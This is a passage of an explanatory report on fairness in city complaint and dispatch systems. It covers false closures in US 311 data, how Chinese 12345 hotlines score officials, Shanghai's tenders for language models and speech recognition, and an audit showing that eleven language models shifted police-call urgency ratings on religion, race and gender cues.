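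Jain also compared requests of the same type. For example, abandoned vehicle complaints took about 150 days to close in lower-income ZIP codes and 135 in higher-income ones, or 11% longer. Broken alley light complaints took about 65 days in lower-income ZIP codes and 45 in higher-income ones, or 44% longer. A city spokesperson told Jain that ZIP code and income "have no bearing on how services are delivered", and pointed to extra services in Center City and more complex abandoned properties in poorer neighbourhoods. Neither explanation obviously accounts for the gap in alley light repairs.

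These two examples are a good reason to investigate, but they are weaker evidence than Hamel and Holliday's. Jain's article gives no margins of error and no results for most other types of request, and a ZIP code can contain both rich and poor streets. Both findings may also be right, since Philadelphia could have become less equal after 2019 or could differ from the 13-city average.

Another analysis of the city's open data, *Does calling 311 actually work?* (2026), confirms that ZIP codes differ widely, with medians from 2.9 to 18.9 days. It also suggests a less clear pattern than Jain describes. In Strawberry Mansion, Jain once waited two months for a response about a leaning tree, but the median for the ZIP code that includes the neighborhood, 19121, was 6.8 days, near the middle of the list.

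### When "closed" does not mean "fixed"

All these waits end on the date the request was closed, which may not be when the problem was fixed. Jain reports that the city took real action on 27.9% of closed requests in lower-income ZIP codes and 49.7% in higher-income ones. Differences in what people ask for may explain part of this gap, because the city cannot act on every complaint. For instance, Pennsylvania law did not allow it to remove the leaning tree, which stood on private property.

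At a hearing, Philadelphia council members said they often heard from residents whose cases the city had marked "closed" or "unfounded" even though the problem remained. Metro Philadelphia reported that about a third of the more than 20,000 cases sent to the city's building inspectors each year come back "unfounded", mostly because inspectors document no code violation.

Chicago's records have similar problems. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) describes a pothole request that the city's website showed as completed, although staff had left the hole unfilled because of roadworks. They recorded the reason in a note the resident could not see. Building inspectors closed duplicate reports as "no cause", the label for a complaint without a valid problem. The city also had no rule on how soon departments must record finished work, so some requests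 may have been closed well after the work was done.

To measure false closures directly, researchers in New York used AI and public traffic cameras to spot illegally parked vehicles, filed 558 complaints over five days and kept watching the vehicles. *Eye in the sky* reports that police closed 291 of the complaints, or 52%, while the vehicle was still there. According to Vital City's *Why Does the NYPD Ignore So Many Parking Complaints?*, about 9% of complaints were closed in less than a minute, the fastest in 14 seconds.

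A complaint closed in 14 seconds counts in the data as a very fast response. This could distort comparisons between neighbourhoods, because parking complaints are among those New York closes within hours, and slower categories make up a smaller share of reports from richer areas. Some of the short waits in those areas may reflect only fast paperwork. If staff closed more requests in poor areas without doing the work, the recorded waits there would be shorter than the real ones, which could hide unequal treatment.

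Performance targets may encourage staff to close requests before finishing the work. Auditors in Edmonton, Canada, found that some city departments did this and suggested that staff were trying to meet a target for closing requests on time, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Audit raises questions about handling of 311 calls* (2023).

In Dallas, a department can meet its deadlines while a resident keeps waiting. When staff transfer a request, they close it as complete and open a new one with a new deadline. This happens to about 5% of requests. The Dallas City Auditor followed one request that staff transferred four times before delivering a new rubbish cart after 20 days. Staff met all five deadlines, and the city's records count the case as five requests that took an average of four days each.

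Leaving out requests that never close causes a different error. Jain, the New York analysis and *Does calling 311 actually work?* all used only closed requests. The last of these found that Philadelphia had closed just 67% of abandoned vehicle complaints since the start of 2024. Suppose two areas each report ten abandoned cars. The city removes all ten in the first area after 100 days, but in the second it removes five after 50 days and leaves the other five. The median for closed requests is 100 days in the first area and 50 in the second, so the second area looks twice as fast even though five cars are still on the street.

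Hamel and Holliday plotted the hour, weekday and day of the month when requests were closed, comparing areas with different racial makeup and income. Such plots can show whether staff close requests in batches, but not whether they did the work. Photographs of finished repairs would be a more direct check. Chicago's 311 software accepts photographs, but departments rarely upload any, and many lack the mobile technology to do so.

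## China's 12345 hotlines: language models, dialect and neighbourhood wealth

After a Beijing office marks a complaint closed, staff of the city's 12345 hotline phone the person who complained and ask whether anyone got in touch, whether the problem is solved and how satisfied they are. The answers count towards the score of the officials responsible. Calls like these could have exposed many of the false closures in the US records.

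Beijing's 12345 hotline received 25.8 million requests in 2025, 6.6% more than in 2024, according to its annual report, 北京市政务服务和数据管理局's *北京12345市民服务热线2025年度数据分析报告* (2026). Staff answered 16.4 million directly and sent the other 9.4 million as work orders to districts, city departments and state-owned companies. The report puts the resolution rate at 97.3% and the satisfaction rate at 97.7%. The rates for 2024 were 96.7% and 97%, according to the Beijing government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025).

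If the resolution rate applies to every work order, about 250,000 problems remained unsolved. The report lists the number of work orders for each of Beijing's 16 districts, from 67,000 in Yanqing to almost 1.4 million in Chaoyang, but it gives resolution and satisfaction rates only for the city. The unsolved problems could therefore be spread across Beijing or concentrated in a few neighbourhoods.

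### How Beijing scores its officials

Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer (2024), in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system*, follow one complaint through the system, which the city introduced in 2019. A man they call Mr Wang phoned about rubbish at a factory gate. The operator chose one of 2,245 detailed categories and sent the work order to the district, which passed it on to the town. Town officials confirmed receipt nine minutes after the call began. They inspected the site the next day, and village representatives cleared the rubbish. An official phoned Mr Wang with the result and recorded him saying he was satisfied. The hotline then made its own follow-up call.

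The operator or the software also sets the urgency, which determines the deadline. Requests that count as "sudden, collective, and extreme" go straight to the police and the local party committee, who must send someone, resolve the matter and report back within two hours. Faults in water, electricity, gas and heating have a 24-hour deadline. Most other requests get seven days, and complicated ones that involve several departments get 15 to 30. A tenant without heating should get help within a day, but could wait a week if the operator files the complaint as an ordinary building repair.

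Officials' scores combine timely response, resolution and the caller's satisfaction. In 2021, timeliness made up 20% of the score for ordinary requests and 40% for pandemic-related ones. Each month the city's party secretary names the ten best and ten worst of 343 streets and towns. The head of one low-ranked street had to explain the result in six interviews within a week. In *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response*, Li, Zeng and Liu (2026) study the reform as a case of central control overcoming bureaucratic inertia.

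The system gives officials a strong reason to fix what callers report, but it also gives them a reason to want fewer calls. A daily report lists the ten streets and towns with the most requests, and an official in one high-volume town described meetings with party and disciplinary bodies after the town appeared on the list. Requests that conflict with city policy have little chance of success. Officials call them "unreasonable", and they include protests against the demolition of illegal buildings. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues note that the housing the city has demolished in the past decade mostly belonged to migrants, so migrants who object to the policy itself gain little from a quick response.

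### Faster service in richer parts of Shanghai

Scores like Beijing's push officials to satisfy every caller but leave them some choice about whom to serve first. Fu, Li and Yan (2025), in *Does Affluence Influence Authoritarian Responsiveness?*, studied that choice in downtown Shanghai by matching the city's records of service problems to housing prices in individual apartment complexes. These prices measure wealth much more finely than the ZIP codes in the Philadelphia analysis.

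Local governments resolved problems faster in the wealthier complexes, but residents of poorer complexes got a positive resolution about as often. To explain this, Fu and colleagues interviewed street-level officials and built a formal model of their incentives. They conclude that pressure to be efficient leads officials to handle some complaints sooner, which favours affluent areas, but that officials seek a satisfactory result everywhere because they are concerned about social stability.

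Officials can easily meet a deadline while making some neighbourhoods wait longer than others. Under a seven-day rule like Beijing's, repairs on the first and sixth days are both on time, so an official who always served an expensive housing complex first would lose no points for timeliness. If both callers later say the problem is solved, their neighbourhoods will also have the same resolution rate, although one caller waited five days longer. The delay may not matter much for a broken streetlight, but for a flat without heating most of the harm happens during the wait.

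In the 13 US cities, by contrast, Hamel and Holliday found almost no gap between rich and poor areas for the same type of request. Shanghai's gap may have causes other than favouritism. Expensive complexes may have newer buildings and better-staffed property managers, who can let a repair crew in or do small jobs themselves. That would speed up repairs even if officials treated every address alike.

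Officials, not a language model, cause the delay in Shanghai, but a model trained on their records might rate complaints from expensive complexes as more urgent. An auditor could detect this bias by changing only the address in a complaint. That test would not detect a preference for potholes over housing repairs.

### What Shanghai wants language models to do

Shanghai's hotline handles over 12 million calls a year, according to City News Service's *No Voice Too Small* (2025). The city wants to automate some of this work. Its 2026 tender, 上海12345市民服务热线's *采购需求* ("procurement requirements"), covers language models and data analysis, and a separate 上海12345市民服务热线 tender covers speech-to-text software.

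The language model's main task is to draft work orders from call transcripts produced by software. Operators used this at four seats in 2024 and 80 in 2025. For 2026, the hotline wants language-model services at 400 seats and 104 graphics processors to run and train the models.

A tender describes what a buyer wants, which may differ from what it already has or eventually gets. The two documents do give some information about which functions already exist:

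| Function | Status in the tenders |
|---|---|
| Drafting work orders from calls | In use at 80 seats in 2025; 400 seats specified for language-model services in 2026 |
| Choosing the office that gets the work order | In use; the hotline wants an improved version |
| Choosing the category | New model requested |
| Detecting threats, the caller's gender and anonymous callers | Updates to existing models requested |
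| Detecting repeat complaints | Models requested |
| Archiving invalid or abusive messages automatically | Requested; unclear whether any version is in use |

Automatic archiving carries the greatest risk for residents, because a wrongly archived message may never reach an office. It applies to messages left for the hotline, including voice messages. A message from a tenant who swears about a fourth night without heating is both abusive and urgent. Bad speech recognition could also turn a real complaint into nonsense that looks invalid. Beijing tells its operators not to hang up even when they suspect a call is unrelated to the hotline's work, although they need not forward unreasonable requests, such as those from drunk callers.

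The language-model tender does include an instruction to keep human review, from an official who visited the hotline and also asked for prompt responses, accurate dispatch and an outcome for every case. But the hotline lists this among its general policy goals and does not say who should review which decisions. If staff check only the work orders that software forwards, they will never see the messages it archived. The tender also lists reducing the cost of human intervention as an aim.

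The hotline also doesn't say why it identifies callers' gender. It may do so simply to fill in a form or address people correctly. But once gender is in the work order, any later model that sets priorities could use it.

Neither tender requires suppliers to report errors or delays by caller group. The hotline does ask for ten reports on the concerns of special groups, and for dashboards about older people, disabled people, minors, the seriously ill and foreign nationals. These would show what these groups complain about but not how often software misroutes their complaints. Since the hotline already separates complaints by group, it probably has much of the data needed to compare errors across groups.

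According to the language-model tender, the hotline wants a model to judge who is responsible when a department sends a work order back, partly to make the process fairer. This means fairness between departments, but the model could help residents indirectly, because a complaint waits while offices argue about it.

### How an average can hide a bad accent

The speech tender sets a single accuracy target of at least 90% of characters transcribed correctly, covering standard Mandarin and common accents from Shanghai and the neighbouring provinces of Jiangsu and Zhejiang. The hotline does not say whether each accent must reach 90% separately, or how much of the test material should come from each.

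If the target is an average, it permits very poor results for a small group. Suppose the software gets 94% of characters right for most callers. The table shows how low its accuracy for one accent could then fall without the average dropping below 90%:

| Accent's share of all speech | Lowest accuracy for that accent | Errors per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 26 |
| 10% | 54% | 46 |
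| 5% | 14% | 86 |

In the first row, for example, 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 74 = 90. Callers with the accent get 26 errors per 100 characters, and everyone else gets 6. A smaller group affects the average less, so its results can be even worse while the average stays at 90%. These are calculations, not measurements of Shanghai's software, which may do much better. A separate 90% minimum for each accent would rule out all three cases.

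Errors also accumulate across a phrase. If a street name has five characters and each has the same independent chance of being right, the whole name is correct 73% of the time at 94% accuracy per character (0.94⁵), but only 22% of the time at 74% (0.74⁵). Real results should be better, because software can often correct a character from its context or from a list of street names. But context helps least with names and addresses, since nothing else in the sentence reveals the street.

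The target does not cover callers who speak Shanghainese, which is a different variety of Chinese from Mandarin with a Shanghai accent. Many older residents are most at ease in Shanghainese. The hotline wants suppliers to keep improving recognition of it but sets no minimum. The target also leaves out strong accents from farther away, such as those of migrants from Sichuan or Henan. The tender does set exact figures for speed and reliability, requiring the service to be available 99.99% of the time and the average delay at the end of a sentence to be under 300 milliseconds.

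Suppliers must test each new version and report how it compares with the old one. The tender does not require these results to be broken down by accent, though the hotline could easily ask for that. Checking for differences between accents later would require the hotline's own recordings, because the supplier's system may not store the original audio and must delete its transcripts within 15 days.

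### From a badly written work order to the wrong office

*Big-Data-Assisted Urban Governance* (2025) shows how small errors in a work order can delay a complaint. In one case from a Chinese city's hotline, the caller had not made clear which district the problem was in, so the work order went to the wrong office and the case finished late. In another, the record had "false parking" instead of "illegal parking", so software could not classify the problem and the case remained incomplete. Speech recognition can make the same kind of mistake by confusing words that sound alike.

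The study covers 266,850 work orders from January 2019 to July 2021. Its score for the quality of each record adds up six measures:

- how confidently a language model could assign a category
- whether the office that handled the case was the one the model predicted
- the share of characters without spelling errors
- whether the address in the text matched the address field
- how closely neighbouring sentences were related in meaning
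- how closely each sentence was related to the rest of the text.

Offices completed a larger share of the work orders with higher scores. This does not prove that better writing caused the difference, because simple problems are easier both to describe and to fix. But work orders sent to the predicted office were less likely to be completed. The researchers attribute this to imbalanced data, since about 95% of the work orders matched the prediction. That is plausible, but it leaves the study with better evidence for the benefits of clear descriptions and correct addresses than for those of accurate dispatch.

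The score also favours typical complaints. A model will usually be less confident about a rare problem, or about a caller who reports two problems at once, even if the operator has recorded everything correctly. Very short records could score zero for similarity between sentences. For categories with fewer than 100 work orders, the researchers used a language model, Qwen-7B, to reword existing ones until there were 100. Their software therefore learned about rare complaints partly from paraphrases of a few examples. A city that used such a score to decide which complaints were ready to send out could delay people with unusual problems.

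Zhang (2024), in *Understanding the relationship between normative records of appeals and government hotline order dispatching*, found that more standardised writing made work orders less complex, and that a model could predict from the text whether dispatch would succeed with 89.6% accuracy. That accuracy means little unless we know how often dispatch succeeds. If 90% of work orders reached the right office, a program that always predicted success would be right 90% of the time.

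*基于语义分析的智能分类和自助派单方法研究* (2025), a study of automatic classification and dispatch, reports that its models put over 84% of work orders in the right category and sent over 75% to the right office. Such models could save clerks time by suggesting an office, but if nobody checked the suggestions, up to a quarter of residents would have to wait while the wrong office sent their complaint back.

Writing skill will probably matter more as residents submit more complaints without an operator's help. On the phone, a good operator can ask for a missing street name and put a confused account in order. In the self-service channels that Shanghai wants, software would classify and dispatch what residents submit. If someone wrote "the thing by the gate is broken again", the software would need to ask for the missing details, as an operator would have.

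Hangzhou already has an assistant that does some of this, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside a local news app. 郑 (2026), a reporter for the newspaper *China City News*, describes a user reporting a broken public bicycle station through it. The system extracted the key facts, classified the problem as needing a person on site and sent the report to the bicycle company, which had the station working again by the next day. The city's policy is to use AI first, with staff as backup.

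Hangzhou reports that the assistant is 95.2% accurate. In 2025 people asked it 62,314 questions and it answered 59,370 of them, or 95.3%. Because the two percentages are so close, the "accuracy" may be the share of questions that got an answer, right or wrong. The assistant is a small part of the service, since Hangzhou's hotline took 8.6 million requests in 2024.

### Why detecting threats could reward some callers

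Chinese officials have good reason to watch for threats in complaints. A caller who threatens suicide needs help at once, and a crowd outside a government building can damage an official's career. But if threats also bring faster service, equally needy people who ask politely wait longer than those who threaten.

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested this on the online forums of 2,103 Chinese counties. They posted a request from an invented man who had lost his job, as had his wife, and who had a sick mother and a son at school. He asked for help in getting Dibao, a cash benefit for people on very low incomes. Each county received one of four versions, chosen at random. One version was the plain request, and the others each added a short passage:

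| Addition to the request | Effect on the chance of a reply |
|---|---|
| Others are in the same position and may act together | +10 percentage points |
| He will report the matter to higher officials | +8 points |
| He is a loyal, long-standing party member | +4 points, not statistically significant |

The plain request got a reply from 32% of counties, so either threat raised the reply rate by about a quarter to a third. Counties were assigned a version at random, so the threats must have caused the increase. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly. However, Chen and colleagues measured only written replies, which fall far short of a benefit or a repair.

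Officials also respond to requests that carry no threat. In earlier experiments for *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, Distelhorst and Hou (2017) sent 1,225 ordinary requests for information to city governments' online "Mayor's Mailboxes", and 43% received a helpful answer. Cities with more social unrest gave better service, as did those with more modern economies. Distelhorst and Hou argue that governments answer even harmless questions because they learn from citizens' letters what is going wrong, and people stop writing if nobody replies.

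Evidence from a 12345 hotline itself suggests that threats can have a much larger effect on priority than on written replies. *Definition and criteria for determining the discursive strategies appearing in citizen complaints*, a statistical supplement, covers 254,254 complaints to a city that the researchers call J City, all from 2019. They estimated how features of a complaint related to whether human operators gave it priority, while allowing for its topic and other differences:

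| Feature of the complaint | Difference in the chance of priority |
|---|---|
| Threat of self-harm | +87 percentage points |
| Threat to petition higher authorities | +68 points |
| Explicit request for fast action | +15 points |
| Words for an acute danger, such as a gas leak | +8 points |
| Mention of a vulnerable person, such as a baby or a disabled relative | +7 points |
| Caller is a woman and not a man | −0.8 points |
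| Repeat complaint | −5 points |

There is a good case for prioritising threats of self-harm, but a weaker one for giving a threat to petition the government about nine times as much weight as a mention of a gas leak or people trapped in a lift. The comparison is imperfect, because people with worse problems may threaten more often and a list of danger words is a crude measure of severity. Operators may also have been ordered to flag possible petitions, but this would still favour callers who know what to threaten.

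A Beijing street official told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that people are getting better at wording complaints so that the system treats them as urgent. New arrivals, people with little education and those who fear the authorities probably know less about how to do this. But none of these studies measured which groups make threats, so it is unclear whether the advantage goes mostly to richer or poorer callers.

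Shanghai's tender does not specify what happens after the software detects a threat. If the software only alerts a trained person, it could save lives without changing anyone else's place in the queue. If a threat automatically raises a call's priority, the software would favour callers who make threats, as J City's operators did, but more consistently and on every call. Shanghai could guard against this by treating threats of self-harm separately from threats to petition, as the researchers did when they labelled J City's complaints. A caller in danger would then get immediate help, but threatening to write to the mayor would not move a parking complaint ahead of a report of a gas leak.

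J City's operators also gave more priority to complaints with more negative language. Automatic archiving could reverse this for the angriest callers if it treated their messages as abuse. The operators gave slightly less priority to repeat complaints, whereas New York's parks department uses the number of reports to decide which trees to inspect. Software that detects repeats could therefore help or harm persistent callers, depending on how the city uses the result.

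Detection will also work less well for some callers than for others. The Chinese word for jumping off a building has two characters. If errors in each character are independent, a transcript with 94% accuracy contains the whole word 88% of the time, and one with 74% accuracy only 55% of the time. Even with text from the hotline's written records, the researchers' two best classifiers missed about 15% of the self-harm threats in J City. The software could therefore miss a suicide threat because the caller has a strong accent.

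## Police dispatch: an audit of eleven language models

J City's records show how human operators rated real complaints, but the callers who made threats may also have had worse problems. A test can avoid this difficulty by changing one detail of an invented call and keeping the rest the same. Guey and colleagues did this with calls to the police and asked eleven language models how urgent each call was. Because this was a test, the models' ratings did not delay help for anyone.

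### Fifteen calls, each in two versions

The models had to choose one of five levels adapted from the Police Priority Dispatch System, which emergency centres across the United States use:

| Level | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| OMEGA | 1 | No officer needed; a telephone report is enough |
| ALPHA | 2 | Routine and non-urgent |
| BRAVO | 3 | Past crimes, minor hazards and possible dangers that nobody witnessed |
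| DELTA | 4 | Officers needed immediately, for crimes in progress or just committed |
| ECHO | 5 | Immediate danger that requires specially trained staff |

Each of the 15 calls had two versions that differed in a single feature (a minimal pair), so that feature should explain any difference in how a model rated them. In five pairs, one version gave a person in the call a turban, hijab, kufi or Muslim name, and the other had no such cue. In another five, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or did not mention race. The last five compared a woman with a man in the same role, so they had no neutral version.

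In one of the race pairs, the caller has just arrived home after a man followed them for several blocks. Each model rated both versions 30 times, with ten different sets of opening and closing phrases, such as "Hi, can you hear me?" Guey and colleagues calculated the shift by subtracting the mean score without the cue from the mean score with it. Suppose a model rates the neutral version DELTA all 30 times, for a mean of 4. If it rates the version with a Black suspect DELTA 15 times and BRAVO 15 times, the mean is 3.5 and the shift is −0.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a shift of −0.5 on this call in English, though its individual ratings may have differed from those in this example.

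How long a call waits at each priority level depends on the city. Columbus, Ohio, uses its own five-level scale, which Pandey (2024) describes in *Coding Bias*. Dispatchers there aim to send officers immediately for the top two levels, within 30 minutes for the third and within an hour for the fourth. A drop from the second level to the third could turn an immediate dispatch into a half-hour wait.

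The test gave 11 models 15 calls, each in two versions and two languages, and repeated every combination 30 times, producing 19,800 answers. For most averages, Guey and colleagues used only the size of each shift, because shifts of +0.4 and −0.4 would otherwise cancel out. These averages measure how far a cue moved the ratings, but not who would gain or lose.

### Ratings moved when the danger was unclear

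Six calls described violence under way, such as a stabbing or a street fight. The models rated almost all of these DELTA whatever the cue, and the mean absolute shift was 0.015 levels. For the other nine calls, which were more ambiguous and included loitering, an abandoned bag and a past theft, the mean shift was 0.207 levels, equivalent to moving about one answer in five by a whole level. The shift was at least half a level in 34 of the 330 combinations of model, call and language, all of them involving ambiguous calls.

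Instructing the models to judge only the incident and any danger was not enough to prevent these shifts.

The contrast between the two groups is large, but Guey and colleagues appear to have defined the groups after seeing which ratings changed, which makes their significance test less informative. The scale is also coarse. About 46% of real calls under the system are DELTA, and a centre with two DELTA calls and one free patrol car still has to choose between them. If a cue slightly lowered a model's estimate of how urgent a stabbing was, the effect would not show up unless it changed the level.

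The size of the shift also depended on the cue and the language. These are the mean absolute shifts, in levels:

| Cue | Both languages | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.193 | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.117 | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.082 | 0.109 | 0.055 |

Gender mattered about twice as much in Mandarin as in English, and race about half as much. Averaging over all three cues hides both differences, because the averages for the two languages are almost the same (0.133 and 0.128). For gender, the correlation between a model's shifts in the two languages was 0.295, so a police force that tested a model only in English would learn little about its treatment of women in Mandarin.

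Language may be only part of the reason, because the interpreter who produced the Mandarin calls also moved them to Chinese streets and institutions. A model might react differently to a Black man in a Chinese city than to one in an American city, whatever language the caller speaks.

### The same cue could raise or lower a rating

The average shifts for individual calls show the direction. A plus means that the models gave a higher priority to the version with the cue, or to the female version in the gender pairs:

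| Call | Cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man abandons a bag in a subway station | Muslim appearance or name | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man with a backpack loiters near a monument | Muslim appearance or name | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Stranger follows the caller home | Woman instead of man | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| Caller hears screaming, later sees bruises on a neighbour | Woman instead of man | +0.091 | +0.202 |
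| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Black suspect | +0.116 | no clear shift |
| Man follows the caller home | Black suspect | −0.220 | −0.110, not statistically significant |

In English, nine of the eleven models rated the bag call higher when the person appeared to be Muslim. The monument call moved down, mostly because of large drops in a few models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it 1.667 levels lower in English and two levels lower in Mandarin. These results don't fit the idea that the models simply treated Muslims as more dangerous, which should have moved both calls up.

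When the man who followed the caller was Black, seven models gave the English call a lower priority. DeepSeek V3.2 lowered it by 1.133 levels. Guey and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid racist answers may have overcorrected them, though they did not test this. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports that researchers who tested models in hiring raised the same possibility after the models rated women and people of colour above white men.

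Whatever the cause, a model that is less likely to treat a Black suspect as dangerous could delay help for a caller who is afraid and alone. It could also create a gap between neighbourhoods, even if it has no addresses. Suppose 60% of the people who report being followed in one area describe a Black man, compared with 10% in another. With a shift of −0.22, the average priority would be 0.11 levels lower in the first area than in the second. Callers in mostly Black neighbourhoods, many of them Black themselves, would probably be harmed most.

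Guey and colleagues did not establish the correct level for any call, so it is unclear whether the lower rating is undertriage. The models underrated the version with the Black suspect if being followed home deserves DELTA, but overrated the neutral version if it deserves BRAVO.

For the same reason, ranking the models by mean absolute shift is weak evidence of which is best at the job. A model that answered BRAVO to every call would have a shift of zero but be useless to a dispatcher. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest shift, 0.269 levels, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest, 0.033.

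### How far the results can stretch

Each cue appeared in only three ambiguous calls. For religion, two of these were an abandoned bag and a man with a backpack near a monument, both of which suggest terrorism. The race calls were a stolen bicycle, a drunk man and a man following someone. The choice of calls may therefore explain why religion had the largest effect. Guey and colleagues warn against reading the order of the three cues as a general ranking of prejudice.

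Three extreme results out of 110 also make up about a quarter of the total shift for religion. They are Claude's two drops on the monument call and one drop by DeepSeek. Without the monument call, Claude's overall average would fall from 0.221, the second highest of the eleven models, to about 0.11.

Another weakness of the race pairs is that no caller describes a white man. A model might react to any description of the suspect, perhaps because it makes the report sound more specific. A third version with a white suspect would separate the effect of race from the effect of a description. The religion pairs could use a similar control, such as a man in a green jacket.

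The 30 runs provide less evidence than 30 independent observations would. Guey and colleagues ran each of the ten sets of phrases three times with the models' temperature set to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from their answers, so the three runs of each set should give almost the same answer. If they are identical, there are effectively ten observations, and the margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as for 30 independent ones. The ten sets also differ only in how the caller says hello and goodbye, so they cannot show how a model would rate other calls about being followed.

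Counting models instead of runs gives a more cautious test. On the English bag call, ratings rose for nine models and fell for one. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 2% of the time. For the call about a Black suspect who follows the caller, the figure is between 2% and 7%, depending on whether the one model whose rating moved the other way did so in English. Guey and colleagues report 0.1% for that call. The models are also not fully independent, because companies train them on much of the same text. There is still good evidence that irrelevant details can move ratings, because some of the shifts are larger than a whole level, but the evidence for any particular average is weaker.

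Several of the tested models are also out of date. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek have released newer models than Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2, and Mistral Large 2411 was already about 18 months old when the study appeared. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the models a city would buy in December 2026. The method should stay useful for longer, and Guey and colleagues have published their code and calls so that a police force can test a new model on its own calls.

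### Are ordinary complaints like the ambiguous calls?

Few people call 311 about an obvious emergency such as a stabbing in progress. Most complaints are more like the nine ambiguous calls, where the text leaves room for judgement. "No heating since yesterday" could describe an inconvenience or a danger, depending on the weather and who lives in the flat. If irrelevant details influence models most when the urgency is unclear, there are many more chances for this to happen on a complaint hotline than on an emergency line.

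Some minor complaints, however, are unambiguous. The closest example among the police calls is the stolen bicycle, where mentioning a Black suspect made no clear difference to the average rating in either language. A routine pothole report probably leaves just as little room for interpretation. The complaints most at risk are likely those that might be serious but lack detail, such as a smell in a stairwell or a crack in a ceiling.

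The cues would also differ. A heating complaint has no suspect, so the cues would come from the tenant's name, address or writing style. Guey and colleagues varied the caller's own identity in at most a few of the gender calls and did not vary dialect or neighbourhood, so their results cannot show whether a model would make a tenant wait longer for writing in dialect or living in a poor neighbourhood. The results are more relevant to complaints about other people, such as noisy neighbours or homeless encampments, which were among the most common subjects in San José's "Other Issues".

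Police non-emergency lines are the closest match, since people call them about loitering, past thefts and suspicious strangers. AI assistants already answer these lines in Colorado Springs and La Mesa. Police in either city could run the same test on their own assistant, using real wording from old calls and adding the caller's dialect and address as cues.

### Human dispatchers make similar mistakes

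People also find ambiguous calls harder. *Re-assessing measurement error in police calls for service* (Simpson and Orosco, 2021) compared the labels on 515,155 calls at dispatch with the labels after officers had dealt with them. Guey and colleagues cite this research as finding that the labels matched for 93% of calls in progress and 83% of others. Dispatchers' true accuracy may be lower, because officers see the dispatcher's label before they arrive and may keep it.

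A label can also change what officers expect to find. In 2009, police in Cambridge, Massachusetts, arrested the Black Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. on his own doorstep after a call about a possible break-in. The caller was hesitant, but the call-taker entered the incident as high priority, according to Gillooly's *Lights and Sirens*. The sergeant later said this contributed to his abrupt manner. Stanford Law School's *911 Dispatchers* adds that the dispatcher never passed on the caller's doubts.

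The best evidence on race comes from Pandey's study of Columbus, which covers only calls that may involve a gun. Because these were real calls, Pandey could not change only the race of the person involved. Pandey instead removed mentions of race from the call-takers' written summaries, used a language model to help sort them into 275 groups of similar incidents, and compared calls within the same group and police precinct.

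In domestic conflicts, dispatch staff used the code "person with a gun" for 28.4% of calls involving white people. In similar calls involving people who were not white, the share was 9.6 percentage points higher. In mental health crises, the difference was 6.2 points. The code normally brings at least two officers, one of them trained with a rifle or shotgun, as well as a sergeant and a helicopter. It did not speed up dispatch in domestic conflicts, probably because most of those calls were already urgent. In other gun-related calls, such as robberies, officers were dispatched 8.9% faster when the person involved was not white.

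The differences barely changed when Pandey controlled for smaller districts, work shifts and individual call-takers. But the call-takers whose decisions Pandey was studying also wrote the summaries. If they write more alarming summaries about Black suspects, comparing calls with similar summaries would hide part of the bias. If they leave out relevant details, some of the measured difference might have a legitimate cause.

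Dispatchers in Columbus rated calls about non-white people as more threatening, while most of the models whose ratings changed when the suspect in the followed-home call was Black rated that call as less urgent. Both findings can be true because Pandey compared non-white with white people in gun calls, and Guey and colleagues compared a Black man with a man of unstated race in calls without a gun. When the Black man was drunk and aggressive outside a bar, the models rated the call as more urgent, in line with the dispatchers' ratings.

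Rating a police call too high or too low can do harm. A higher priority helps a frightened caller, but it can also send armed officers who expect violence to someone who has done nothing wrong. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) argues that centres should look for call-takers who routinely rate calls too low or too high. A complaint queue carries little of this danger to suspects, and a higher rating there helps the person who complained but makes everyone behind them wait longer.

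Replacing people with a model would also change how errors spread across callers. Call-takers judge risk differently, so a caller's priority depends partly on who picks up. With a single model, every caller who mentions the same detail could have their priority wrongly raised or lowered in the same way. Such an error could do more total harm, but it would also be easier to find, because a centre can give a model the same call twice, which it cannot easily do with staff.

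### What European law requires

Seattle's fire department uses AI software from the Danish company Corti to help dispatchers decide which calls need a rapid response and which can go to nurses. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington criticised the department for not telling callers about the software, according to Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle’s AI use in 911 calls* (2026).

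In the European Union, software like this would almost certainly count as high-risk under the AI Act, a 2024 law that places its strictest duties on systems that could seriously harm people. The high-risk list includes systems that classify emergency calls or decide which calls get police, firefighters or ambulances first. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, look for bias and correct it, ensure accuracy, allow for human oversight and keep monitoring the systems once they are in use. The act does not require minimal pairs or any other specific test for bias.

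The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software as high-risk if it assigns an urgency to calls to 112, Europe's emergency number. Software that only alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening call in the queue is also high-risk, because adding a human decision does not change the classification. Software that only transcribes calls is not high-risk, even though a bad transcript can hide an emergency. But if a supplier combines transcription with software that sets the urgency, the two count as one high-risk system. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission has set no formal timetable for adopting them, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

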